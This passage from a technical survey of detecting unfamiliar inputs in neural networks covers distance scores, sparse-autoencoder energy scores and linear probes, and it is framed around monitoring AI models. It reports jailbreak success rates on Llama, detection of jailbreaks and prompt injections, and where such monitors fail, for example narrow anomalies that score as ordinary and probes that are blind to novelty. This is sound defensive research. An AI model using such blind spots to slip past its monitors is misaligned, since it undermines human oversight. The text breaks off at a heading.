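Every distance score beat the maximum softmax probability on average, so the activations carry information about unfamiliar images that is missing from the confidence score. Nearest neighbours beat the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Normalisation helped by 7.6 points in the larger collection of models and only 1.2 in the smaller one, partly because a few networks in the larger collection were extreme cases. On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, the plain distance missed 95.5% of OOD images and the normalised one 44.5%. The lowest miss rate on any of the 44 models was 17.7%.

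Janiak and colleagues also varied the degree of normalisation by dividing each vector z by ‖z‖^β, so that β = 0 leaves it unchanged and β = 1 normalises it fully. The best β differed widely between models and test sets and was sometimes negative. A negative β exaggerates differences in length.

An operator can't choose β by testing it on the anomalies that matter, because those are unknown in advance. Janiak and colleagues therefore chose it from two measurements of ordinary activations. They measured the number of directions in which neighbouring activations vary, and how steeply the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. This reduced the average miss rate slightly, from 36.0% to 35.3%. The two measurements also help to predict which models a distance score will work well on. Classification accuracy was a poor predictor, and detection was often no better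 on a model that was over ten points more accurate than another.

### Which layer to store

The original Mahalanobis detector, from 2018, combined distances from several layers. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) describes the detector's score as a weighted sum of these distances, with one weight per layer. Finding the best weights requires examples of OOD data, so the detector may be tuned to those examples. Most later work, including the ImageNet results in the table, uses only the layer just before the logits.

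Another kind of score supports this choice. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) computed a confidence score at every layer of several pretrained vision models by passing intermediate activations through each model's own final stage. For most models, the score detected OOD images best at or near the last layer. The test may underrate earlier layers, because the final stage was trained on the last layer's activations. A distance score fitted separately to each layer would avoid this problem.

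Combining layers worked better than replacing the last layer with another one. Averaging over three to six well-chosen layers gave the largest gains, and Meza De la Jara and colleagues found a way to choose them using only ordinary images. For one version of CLIP, the share of OOD images missed fell from 42.3% to 30.7% on average across four test sets, but on one of them it rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. The best combination of layers also changed with the reference set, so an operator who picks layers on one dataset should expect to pick them again for the next.

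### Pooling over the tokens of a text

A language model produces one activation vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The usual approach is to average a text's vectors and compute the Mahalanobis distance of the average, but averaging can erase what makes the text unusual. *AP-OOD* (February 2026) illustrates this with texts of two tokens. The tokens' activations are near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in ordinary texts and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in unusual ones, so both kinds of text average to roughly (0, 0).

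The method replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns several query vectors w and, for each one, weights token s in proportion to exp(β w·z_s), so tokens that align with the query get more weight. (This β is unrelated to the one used in normalisation.) With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the token (1, 1) in the ordinary text gets 98% of the weight, and the dot product of w with the pooled vector is 1.93. In the unusual text, both tokens get equal weight and the dot product is 0, so the dot product now clearly distinguishes the two kinds of text.

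The anomaly score is the sum, over all queries, of the squared difference between this value for the new text and the same value for the pooled training texts. With β = 0 and as many queries as activations, the score reduces to the standard Mahalanobis distance. The queries can be learned from ordinary texts alone, by training them to give those texts low scores. An extra term in the loss stops the queries from shrinking to zero, which would make every text score low.

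The main experiment used PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC articles. Such models can fail strangely on unfamiliar news sources. In earlier research, one often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". With activations from the part of the model that processes the input, the Mahalanobis distance missed 92% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, while the new method missed 13%. Averaged over four sources, including Reddit posts and chat dialogues, the Mahalanobis distance missed 40% and the new method missed 5%. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own output, missed 63%.

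Translation was much harder. For a model that translates English into French, the best version of the new method missed 70% of unusual texts on average, compared with 77% for perplexity and 80% for the Mahalanobis distance on input activations. *AP-OOD* suggests that perplexity is more competitive here because a sentence has few correct translations, so an improbable output indicates a problem, whereas an article has many acceptable summaries. Wrong labels may also explain some of the misses. One set labeled unusual, on which the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.49, is a standard collection of news sentences that may not be unusual for this model.

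### When the score measures length

Texts from two sources may also differ in length, and a score that tracks length will separate them even if the content is familiar. To test for this, Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, binned texts by token count and drew equal numbers of ordinary and anomalous texts from each bin.

The experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and four tasks. In each task, the reference set contained only ordinary texts, and the anomalies were toxic chat messages, hateful tweets, spam or jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards). The anomalies are out of distribution only relative to the reference set.

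One score, adapted from a hallucination detector, combines how widely a text's token activations spread around their mean with how far they drift between layers. Matching the texts for length lowered its AUROC from 0.919 to 0.530 on spam and from 0.836 to 0.455 on jailbreaks. In the original spam data, the anomalous messages averaged 2.3 times the length of the ordinary ones, so the score had mostly been separating long messages from short ones.

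Length matching hurt some scores but improved others. Saghir's main detector computes a Mahalanobis distance from nine features that summarise how activations change from layer to layer, such as how sharply their direction turns. On spam, its AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.848 after matching, although matching kept only 30% of the texts. The AUROC of another score, based on how much a text's distance from the reference fluctuates between layers, rose from 0.528 to 0.805. Researchers therefore can't correct for length by subtracting a fixed amount from published results.

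### When unusual texts score as more ordinary

Even after length matching, the distance score tended to rate some kinds of anomaly as more ordinary than normal text. Its AUROC was 0.444 on hateful tweets held out from development, where chance is 0.5. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine features. On toxic chat, the distance score reached 0.457, which is within the margin of error of chance, and the classifier reached 0.656.

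The cause lies in what a distance score averages over. Take a single activation z and a reference mean μ. For a group of inputs with mean ν, each deviation from the reference splits into two parts:

z − μ = (z − ν) + (ν − μ).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the group gives

E[(z − μ)²] = E[(z − ν)²] + 2(ν − μ)E[z − ν] + (ν − μ)².

The middle term is zero, because deviations from a group's own mean average to zero. The mean squared distance is therefore the group's variance plus the squared displacement of its centre. With many activations, the same steps give

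mean squared distance = (ν − μ)ᵀ P (ν − μ) + tr(PC),

where P is the inverse covariance of the reference set, C is the group's own covariance, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

A group can therefore have a mean farther from the reference mean and still score as more normal on average. Suppose the reference inputs have mean 0 and variance 4, while a new group has mean 1 and variance 1. The mean squared distance from 0 is 4 for the reference inputs but only 1 + 1 = 2 for the new group. Dividing both by the reference variance gives mean squared Mahalanobis distances of 1 and 0.5.

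If both groups are Gaussian, the AUROC of the distance score in this example is 0.41. A classifier trained on labeled examples could learn that the new group tends to have higher values and rank inputs by z itself, which would give an AUROC of 0.67. Both scores use the same activation, but taking the distance discards its sign, which is the useful part here.

Saghir found this pattern in the real data. Hateful tweets and toxic messages were more tightly clustered than ordinary texts, but their centres were farther from the reference mean. To test whether the clustering mattered, Saghir scaled every anomalous point's distance from its group's centre until the spread term matched that of the ordinary texts. In the example, this means doubling each deviation from 1, which raises the new group's mean squared distance to 5 and the AUROC to 0.54.

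The table gives results on length-matched texts held back from development. The middle columns show how much each term adds to the anomalous group's mean squared distance, compared with the ordinary group's.

| Anomalies | Centre | Spread | AUROC | AUROC with equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat | +0.7 | −2.4 | 0.457 | 0.572 |
| Hateful tweets | +0.4 | −2.1 | 0.444 | 0.545 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.1 | −1.1 | 0.657 | 0.685 |
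| Spam | +5.1 | +4.3 | 0.742 | 0.636 |

Equalising the spread moved detection of toxic chat and hateful tweets from below chance to above it, although the margin of error for hateful tweets still included 0.5. It made spam harder to detect, because the wide spread of those messages had helped distinguish them. The change for jailbreaks was inconclusive, with only 18 texts per group.

The test supports the geometric explanation but offers no practical fix. It requires knowing which texts are anomalous, and it changes the features without changing any text, so some of the altered points may not correspond to anything a person could write. It also doesn't explain why hateful tweets cluster. One possibility is that they share a few subjects and phrases, while ordinary tweets can be about anything.

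The reversal appeared across several models and datasets. In five models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters, 19 of 20 comparisons stayed on the same side of chance, and the other was exactly at chance. Saghir then fixed the method in advance and tried it on new data. It ranked toxic comments from a news-comment dataset slightly backwards (0.467), though a preliminary test on the same source had been inconclusive. It also ranked ironic tweets backwards (0.435), while a classifier trained on labelled data again reached 0.614. Nobody has run this test on a frontier model.

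Normalising the features did not reliably fix the problem either. Scaling them to length 1 raised the result on the news comments from 0.467 to 0.521, which is too close to 0.5 to count as detection.

### Where distance worked on text

Changes of subject were easier to detect. The layer-to-layer score had an AUROC of 0.79 on encyclopaedia entries from an unfamiliar category, and 0.69 on texts about sport when the reference set was world news. It reached 0.71 on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input to hijack it. These three results came from a further ten comparisons, of which five were clearly above chance and the other five were inconclusive.

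A simpler score often did better than the layer-to-layer score. Saghir averaged each text's token activations at the last layer and measured the distance from that average to its ten nearest neighbours in the reference set. This gave an AUROC of 0.90 for sport against world news and 0.89 for spam. It also beat the layer-to-layer score on all six datasets in a test of unfamiliar topics and user requests, where AUROCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.92. But on toxic chat the reversal was even stronger, with an AUROC of 0.30.

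This pattern makes sense if distance mainly reflects a change of subject. A sports report uses different vocabulary and concepts from a report on world politics, whereas a toxic message may resemble an ordinary one in most respects and need not be unfamiliar to the model. Some of the reversals are therefore failures to detect harm rather than failures to detect unfamiliar inputs. Still, the geometry applies to any new group that is narrow and lies close to a varied reference set, and unfamiliar inputs could form such a group.

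Confidence-based scores had the opposite weakness. In an earlier round of tests, a score based on the model's highest logits reached 0.61 on toxic chat and 0.37 on spam, while nearest neighbours reached 0.34 and 0.93. An operator who had seen only the toxic-chat results would have chosen the worse detector for spam.

### What labels add

Flipping the sign of the scores corrects a reversed ranking, turning an AUROC of 0.444 into 0.556, but on spam it would turn 0.742 into 0.258. A reference set of ordinary texts can't show which tasks need the flip because it contains no anomalies. Saghir used a small labelled validation set to choose the sign for each task, which raised the average AUROC over the four tasks from 0.575 to 0.625. This method depends on examples of the anomaly in question, so it is no longer a detector of unknown anomalies.

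Choosing the better of the two directions after seeing the test labels hides this problem. The resulting score shows that the two groups differ, but an operator who had set an alarm for large distances would have had the inputs ranked in reverse.

Flipping the sign also recovers only part of the information, because reducing the nine features to one distance discarded most of what distinguished the two groups. Saghir trained a flexible classifier on the distance alone that could flag any range of distances. It reached 0.547 on hateful tweets, compared with 0.644 for the linear classifier given all nine features.

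A classifier trained on labelled examples keeps that information, but it learns the direction of the anomalies in its training data. The one trained on toxic chat and hateful tweets scored only 0.555 on toxic news comments, and the margin of error included chance. Those comments came from a new source but were still toxic text, and a different kind of anomaly could lie in another direction.

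## Sparse autoencoder features and reconstruction error

A distance score reduces an input's activations to a single number, which doesn't show what was unusual about them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. People can often describe what a feature responds to, such as a breed of dog or a kind of historical event. An unfamiliar input may need more features than usual, or rarer ones, or it may leave a large reconstruction error because no combination of features fits.

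Experiments have found that unfamiliar inputs activate more SAE features and produce larger reconstruction errors. Detectors based on SAEs do about as well as distance scores or somewhat better. Their detections are hard to interpret, though, because researchers choose the text or images used to train the SAE, and a poor fit may only show that they chose too narrow a set.

### How an SAE describes activations

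An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. Given the activations x from one layer, the encoder computes a strength for every feature:

z = ReLU(Wx + b).

Each feature also has a direction in activation space. These directions are the columns of the matrix D, which is called the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds the results to get the reconstruction Dz. A dictionary usually has far more features than the layer has activations. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with 8 and 32 times as many features as activations for every layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

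Training minimises

loss = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by the constant λ. This sparsity penalty pushes most strengths to zero.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation vector (3, 4) is 5 times (0.6, 0.8). It is also 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), but those strengths add up to 7 instead of 5, so the penalty is lower for the description with one feature.

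The vector (4, 3) lies along none of the three directions. Using (0.6, 0.8) alone, at its best strength of 4.8, leaves an error of 1.96. Adding (1, 0) as a second feature removes the error. An unfamiliar input can therefore raise the number of features, the error, or both. For (−3, 4), the error can't fall below 9 however many features are used, because strengths can't be negative and no direction has a negative first entry.

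The encoder computes all the feature strengths in one step instead of searching for the best combination, so it may describe an unfamiliar input less accurately than the dictionary would allow.

Many recent SAEs replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. The number of active features is then almost always k, so it can't serve as a warning. He et al. trained their SAEs with such a rule but then replaced it with a fixed threshold, which lets the number of active features vary around an average of 50.

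An active feature is weak evidence that an input is familiar. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, note that a ReLU feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, including regions that contain no training data. For example, a feature with weights (1, 0) and offset −1 has a strength of 1 at both (2, 0) and (2, 100). If all the training data lay near (2, 0), the second input would be far outside it but would still activate the feature at an ordinary strength. Detecting the difference would require other features or the reconstruction error.

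### The energy score

*At the Edge of Understanding* combines the number of active features, their rarity and the reconstruction error into an "energy score":

energy = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ ln[(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ].

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which feature i is active. The logarithm gives rare features more weight. A feature active on half the examples has a weight of 0, one active on 1% has a weight of 4.6, and one active on 0.01% has a weight of 9.2. A feature active on 90% of examples has a weight of −2.2, so common features can lower the score.

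Suppose an input's reconstruction error is 1.5 times the median, and it activates three features with a strength of 2 each. If these features are active on 50%, 1% and 0.01% of training examples, the energy is 1.5 + 2 × (0 + 4.6 + 9.2) = 29.1.

Almost all of that total comes from the features. The same may be true of the published scores. By definition, the reconstruction error term has a median of 1 on the SAE's training data, while the mean energy of ordinary text in the main experiment was 527.9. Unless the two errors in the ratio use different units, reconstruction error makes up less than 1% of a typical score.

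### Typos in children's stories

That experiment used the small character-level model, which has eight layers and 25 million parameters and was trained only on TinyStories. The researchers trained an SAE for each layer on the same stories, then added typos to new stories by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a character with one from a nearby key, or changing capitalization.

The number of distinct features that became active at layer 6 over the course of a story rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features became active than on the clean version.

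Mean energy rose from 527.9 on clean stories to 568.7 when half of the words had typos. When only 20% of words had typos, the scores overlapped heavily with those of clean stories. Mean energy also rose with changes of style, to 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare. The table gives the AUROC for telling stories with typos from clean ones. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
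|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Almost one time in five, a clean story gets a higher energy score than a story with typos in 20% of its words. A reader would notice that many typos within the first sentence or two.

For the heavier typos, *At the Edge of Understanding* also reports how many individual stories an alarm would catch. A threshold two standard deviations above the mean for ordinary stories flagged 99.8% of stories with typos and 2.3% of clean ones. A threshold of three standard deviations flagged 88.6% and 0.2%. If 100 of 100,000 stories had typos, the lower threshold would raise about 100 correct alarms and 2,300 false ones, so 4% of its alarms would be correct. The higher threshold would raise about 89 correct alarms and 200 false ones, so 31% would be correct. This is a respectable result for a rare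 anomaly, but the typos in this test misspelled four out of five words.

The energy score and the Mahalanobis distance tend to flag different stories when the shift is mild. Among stories with typos in 20% of words, the correlation between the two scores was −0.07, although each score separates these stories from clean ones better than chance. A detector that combined them might therefore do better than either alone. With typos in 80% of words, the correlation was 0.66, so the two scores tend to flag the same stories when the shift is severe.

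A fine-tuning experiment suggests that the energy score reflects something about the model as well as the text. The researchers sorted stories with typos into ten equal groups by score and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each group. When they sorted by energy, training on the highest-scoring group gave a final loss on new misspelled text 2.9% lower than training on the lowest-scoring group. The difference was 1.6% when they sorted by Mahalanobis distance and 0.1% when they sorted by entropy. High-energy stories apparently contained more of what the model had not yet learned, though they may also have differed in other ways, such as having a more varied vocabulary.

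### Benchmark questions and jailbreaks

The signal was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data almost certainly included many typos. Mean energy on the stories rose from 771.8 to 858.9 when 80% of words had typos, and the energy distributions with and without typos overlapped more than in the small model.

Typos also lowered Llama's accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when just 5% of the words had typos. On a version of the test designed to exclude questions that models might have memorised, accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3% when 75% of words had typos, and the number of active features rose by about 10%.

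These results don't show that the feature count can identify wrong answers. Adding typos makes questions harder and also activates more features, so errors and the feature count would rise together even if the count didn't predict which questions the model gets wrong. A better test would fix the number of typos and check whether the model makes more mistakes on questions that activate more features.

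The same paper treats successful jailbreaks as another kind of unfamiliar input. Of 9,938 adversarial prompts, 46% got Llama to comply with a harmful request. The researchers picked the 100 features most correlated with success. On average, 10.2 of these were active in successful prompts, compared with 5.3 in failed ones. Some of this gap is due to how they picked the features, but successful prompts also activated more features overall, which doesn't depend on that choice.

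A detector based only on the number of extra active features correctly classified 67% of the successful jailbreaks and 68% of the failed ones. Random guessing would get 50% of each. Since every prompt was an attempted jailbreak, these figures don't measure how often it would flag ordinary requests.

### Comparing feature patterns in image classifiers

An unfamiliar input may activate a normal number of features in an abnormal combination. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a detector called SAID on this idea. It works as follows:

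1. Train a top-k SAE on ImageNet activations at each of several layers of an image classifier.
2. For every class and layer, compute the average strength of each feature.
3. For a new image, take the class that the classifier predicts. At each layer, compute the cosine similarity between the image's feature strengths and that class's averages.
4. Average the similarities over the layers, and raise an alarm if the result is low.

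Cosine similarity depends on the relative strengths of the features, not their overall size. Suppose the average feature strengths for a class are (3, 4, 0). An image with strengths (6, 8, 0) has a similarity of 1, because it activates the same features in the same proportions. An image with strengths (0, 4, 3) has a similarity of 16/25 = 0.64.

Ignoring size makes scaled-up inputs harder to detect, just as normalisation makes them harder to detect with the Mahalanobis distance. The energy score usually keeps growing as inputs are scaled up, because both the error and the feature strengths increase.

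On a vision transformer, SAID had an average AUROC of 0.924 over eight sets of OOD images. The best of seven other detectors, the Mahalanobis distance, averaged 0.894. The improvement was uneven:

| OOD images | SAID | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (near shift) | 0.726 | 0.713 |
| NINCO (near shift) | 0.873 | 0.864 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 0.929 | 0.923 |
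| Textures | 0.953 | 0.893 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.986 | 0.938 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.982 | 0.934 |
| COVID (medical images) | 0.981 | 0.926 |

SAID gained about 0.01 or less on the first four sets but 0.05 to 0.06 on the last four, which look least like ImageNet photographs. On SSB-Hard, SAID only matched the relative Mahalanobis distance, and it missed 84% of that set's images when the threshold accepted 95% of in-distribution images.

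On ResNet-50, an older type of network, SAID's average AUROC was 0.896 and the best alternative's was 0.893, but the alternative missed slightly fewer OOD images (29.3% against 30.5%). On SSB-Hard, SAID's AUROC was 0.643, lower than the 0.725 for a score based on the classifier's highest logit.

Part of SAID's advantage comes from using several layers instead of only the last one. Adding intermediate layers improved its results on every test set. It improved a nearest-neighbour detector even more, although that detector's overall results remained below SAID's. The best layer depended on the images. Textures and corrupted photographs were easiest to detect in earlier layers, and NINCO images in the last.

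Sparsity seems to have contributed little to detecting unfamiliar images. A short list of active features is easier for a person to read, but Karmacharya and colleagues found that detection improved as they allowed more, levelling off at around 448. In the two later layers of the transformer, their SAEs kept 384 of 2,048 features, or 19%, whereas the language-model SAEs from He and colleagues keep about 50 out of tens of thousands.

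SAID also had the best average results on corrupted and restyled ImageNet pictures, which Karmacharya and colleagues counted as OOD. Many operators would want a detector to accept such pictures, and one test in OpenOOD v1.5 counts them as in-distribution.

### Do the active features match the image?

SAE features can also help explain an alarm. Karmacharya and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 the ImageNet pictures that activated each feature most strongly and asked it to label the feature by describing what they had in common. They then asked the same model whether the labels of a new image's strongest features fitted that image, and told it to reject only labels that clearly didn't apply.

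The test used 200 ordinary images, 200 images with unfamiliar content, and 200 corrupted or restyled ones. At every layer, the labels fitted the ordinary images more often than either kind of out-of-distribution image, and the difference was larger in later layers. The classifier may therefore respond to unfamiliar images as if they contained things that aren't there.

A narrow label could produce the same result. If the pictures that activate a feature most strongly all show terriers, GPT-5.5 will probably label it "terriers", but the feature may respond to wiry fur in general. An unfamiliar animal with wiry fur would then correctly activate the feature but still count as a mismatch. The label could not have included that animal because ImageNet contains no pictures of it.

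Using this test as a detector would require a second, more capable model to process every image. An operator with such a model could ask it directly whether the image belongs to one of the known classes. The labels are more useful after an alarm, because they suggest what the classifier was responding to.

### The dictionary has its own training data

An SAE learns only from the activations that researchers collect. A large reconstruction error shows that new activations differ from those, which may be because the model is processing something absent from its own training, or because the researchers left out a kind of input that the model handles routinely.

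The TinyStories experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the model and the SAE learned from the same clean stories. In the Llama experiments, Llama had learned from a vast range of text, while Goodfire had trained the SAE on chat logs. Children's stories and exam questions are therefore probably ordinary text for Llama but less ordinary for the SAE. Comparing clean stories with misspelled versions of them removes much of this problem. The absolute scores are harder to interpret, and a monitor that used them might raise alarms on any text that doesn't resemble a chat.

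In *Llama Scope*, reconstruction error rose on long texts, and the SAEs are a more likely cause than the model. The SAEs were trained on texts cut to 1,024 tokens, then tested on texts of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the average reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active features rose from 50 to 55. Llama 3.1 can process texts of up to 128,000 tokens, so length alone didn't take these texts outside its normal range. However, the long texts came from a different collection, and their content may account for some of the increase.

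A mismatch with the training data doesn't always increase the error, however. He et al. trained their SAEs on activations from the original Llama model as it processed web text, books and code, then applied them to activations from an instruction-tuned version processing chat histories. Performance held up at every layer except the last, even though both the inputs and the model had changed. An SAE can therefore tolerate some changes, but nobody can tell which ones without testing it.

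The error can also be low when the model is failing. Olson, Hinck and colleagues trained SAEs on three image models and tested them on OOD pictures (*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, 2025). They found a ResNet's activations trivially easy to reconstruct, which they attribute to features that are highly specific to ImageNet. Yet a classifier built on those activations correctly labeled only 5% of ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs of familiar classes. A classifier built on DINOv2's activations, which were harder to reconstruct, correctly labeled 58%.

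One explanation is that the ResNet turns unfamiliar pictures into activations much like those of ordinary ones, discarding whatever made them different, so an SAE has nothing unusual to reconstruct. Reconstruction errors from different models are hard to compare because the sizes of their activations differ. Still, the example shows why a low error doesn't mean that the model is handling the input well.

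### The faithfulness gap

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the mismatch between a dictionary and new activations geometrically. Activations tend to be large along a few directions, and those directions change when the inputs change. A dictionary fitted to the old directions then describes the new activations poorly.

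To measure this, they take the r directions along which activations on new inputs are largest on average. These are the top r eigenvectors of M = E[hhᵀ], where h is the activation vector. They also take the r main directions of the dictionary, and define the faithfulness gap as

Δ = ‖Π_OOD − Π_dec‖.

The matrix Π_OOD projects a vector onto the directions of the new activations, and Π_dec does the same for the dictionary. The norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The gap is 0 if the two sets of directions span the same space and √(2r) if they are completely perpendicular. With r = 1, the gap is 0.71 for two directions 30° apart and 1.41 for two at right angles.

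Lim and colleagues prove that the gap controls how much of the activations the dictionary's directions miss. Let the excess error be the average squared error from projecting onto these directions, minus the smallest error that any r directions could achieve. Then

(γ/2) Δ² ≤ excess error ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) Δ²,

where λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M for the new inputs, and γ is the difference between the r-th eigenvalue and the next one.

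Suppose there are two activations, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, and r = 1. The best single direction captures 9 of the total 10 and misses 1. A direction 30° away captures 9 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 = 7 and misses 3, so the excess error is 2. Here γ and λ₁ − λ_d are both 8 and Δ² is 0.5, so both bounds also equal 2.

A related bound limits the gap between the activations' own ordinary and new directions to 2/γ times the size of the change in M, where γ now comes from the ordinary inputs. If the dictionary matches the ordinary directions, a small change in M can create only a small gap between the dictionary and the new directions.

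SAE dictionaries did not match the ordinary directions well. Lim and colleagues measured the gap with r = 64, for which the maximum is 11.31. For a GPT-2 SAE, the gap was 9.76 on ordinary web text and 10.98 on company financial filings. The ratio of 1.1 understates the change because the gap had little room to grow. The corresponding overlap, where 100% means identical spaces, fell from 26% to 6%. For a transcoder, a related tool that predicts a block's output from its input, the gap rose from 5.89 to 9.79.

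The gap between the main directions of GPT-2's activations on web text and on financial filings was 10.33. This measurement doesn't use an SAE, so the SAE can't have caused the gap. But it doesn't show that GPT-2 handled the filings badly. Filings have a specialised vocabulary, and even a model that handled them perfectly would process them differently from ordinary web pages. Like the attribution tests, the measurement needs a batch of inputs, so it can't flag a single one.

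### Repairing the dictionary

Lim and colleagues propose a repair that needs only a few thousand unlabelled activations from the new inputs. It rotates the dictionary onto the main directions of those activations while changing it as little as possible. It can then refit the decoder to reconstruct the new activations more accurately. The encoder stays the same. The whole procedure took half a second on GPT-2.

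To test the repair, Lim and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction loss changed. On prompts designed to cause hallucinations, the change for GPT-2 fell from 0.0406 to 0.0017. Neither the model nor the prompts had changed, so most of the original change in loss must have come from the decoder. The repair was much less effective for Llama 3.1 8B, where the change fell only from 0.0652 to 0.0602. They chose the settings separately for each dataset, using held-out examples of the new text.

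An explanation can be inaccurate even when the gap is closed. Lim and colleagues removed the features that ranked as most important in a GPT-2 transcoder and measured how far the model's top-scoring output fell, with a higher score indicating a more accurate explanation. Rotating the transcoder's dictionary closed the gap completely but lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting the decoder left a larger gap but raised the score to 0.96.

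Repairing the dictionary by refitting its decoder on each new batch would complicate monitoring, because it would reduce the reconstruction error that might have warned the operator. The number and strength of active features would stay the same, since they depend only on the encoder. A low error after the repair would also be weak evidence about the model, because a refitted decoder can learn any regular pattern in the new activations, even one the model never produced during training.

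### An experiment to separate the explanations

The TinyStories setup is well suited to testing whether alarms come from the model or the SAE. Researchers could vary the training data for each independently. They would train one copy of the small model on clean stories and another on stories with typos, then train two SAEs for each copy, one on each kind of story. They would then measure how much the energy score rises when they add typos to new stories.

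| | SAE trained on clean stories | SAE trained on stories with typos |
|---|---|---|
| **Model trained on clean stories** | The published experiment, where energy rises | A rise would come from the model |
| **Model trained on stories with typos** | A rise would come from the SAE | Little or no rise expected |

The SAEs would need equal amounts of training text and similar errors on clean stories, so that neither started with an advantage. Repeating the experiment with several sets of random starting weights would show how much the results vary by chance. In the published version, three more SAEs with different starting weights gave nearly identical energy scores.

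The most informative combination is a model trained on clean text and an SAE trained on text with typos. If energy still rose on typos, text unfamiliar to the model would produce activations that are inherently harder to describe with a few features. If it didn't, the energy score would be another measure of distance from a reference set, in this case the SAE's training data, and an alarm would be evidence about the model only when that set resembled the model's own training data.

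Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *FaithfulSAE*. They trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting weights, then counted how many features in one had a close match in the other. For the language model Pythia 2.8B, 29% of features matched when the SAEs learned from text the model had generated itself. Only 13% to 22% matched when they learned from one of three datasets of instructions and answers, a kind of text that Pythia was not trained to handle. This could be because unfamiliar text produces less regular activations, or because instruction datasets are narrower in content. For the smaller Pythia 1.4B, about 71% of features matched both with the model's own text and with two of the three instruction datasets.

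Training an SAE on a model's own output could also help when a company keeps the model's training data secret. Cho and colleagues gave each model only the marker that begins a text and treated the text it generated as a sample of what it had learned. An SAE trained on such text should have roughly the same blind spots as the model, so an alarm would be easier to interpret. For five of seven models, a smaller share of features often responded to random strings of tokens in these SAEs than in SAEs trained on web text. But they were not more reproducible. For Llama 3.1 8B, 9.1% of their features matched across different starting weights, compared with 9.4% and 10.7% for SAEs trained on two collections of web and other public text.

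## Linear probes on unfamiliar inputs

To build a linear probe, researchers choose a property, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the model represents its input as a likely test. They then collect labelled examples and train a small classifier to predict that property from the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, learns features without researchers specifying them in advance.

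A probe outputs a score for every input, familiar or not. Some probes target a property close to novelty, such as whether the model knows the person in a question, and these respond to unfamiliar material, though unevenly. Probes for other properties can be very inaccurate on unfamiliar inputs while their scores look normal.

### Training a probe

A probe takes the activation vector h from one layer, computes a logit w·h + b, and converts it to a probability:

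p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b but doesn't change the model under study. The loss is −ln p for an example that has the property and −ln(1 − p) for one that lacks it, usually with a penalty on large weights.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict whether a language model would solve a problem before it wrote anything. For one kind of label, the procedure was:

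1. Run the model five times on each problem, and label the problem 1 if the most common answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
2. Record the activations at every layer for the last few tokens of the prompt.
3. Train a probe for each combination of layer, token position and penalty strength, and keep the one that does best on held-back problems.
4. Rescale its outputs on the held-back problems so that they behave like probabilities, then test it once on new problems.

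A simpler method sets w to the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method gave solid results with as few as 160 trivia questions and worked as well with 2,560 as with 48,540.

### Why a probe has no sense of novelty

Suppose a layer has two activations, and a linear probe on that layer has weights (1, 0) and offset 0. For the activation vector (2, 0), the logit is 2 and the probability is 0.88. If an unfamiliar input moves the activations to (5, 0), the logit rises to 5 and the probability to 0.993, no matter how unusual (5, 0) is for this model. If the input instead moves them to (2, 100), a change at right angles to the probe's direction, the logit stays at 2 and the probability at 0.88.

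A linear probe becomes more confident when an activation vector moves farther from the probe's decision boundary, and its output doesn't change when the vector moves parallel to that boundary. A score based on distance from the training data could flag both moves. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per layer, so a linear probe's output is constant along 4,095 independent directions.

A probability near 0.5 isn't a sign of novelty either, since a perfectly familiar borderline case would get the same score.

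### Known and unknown names

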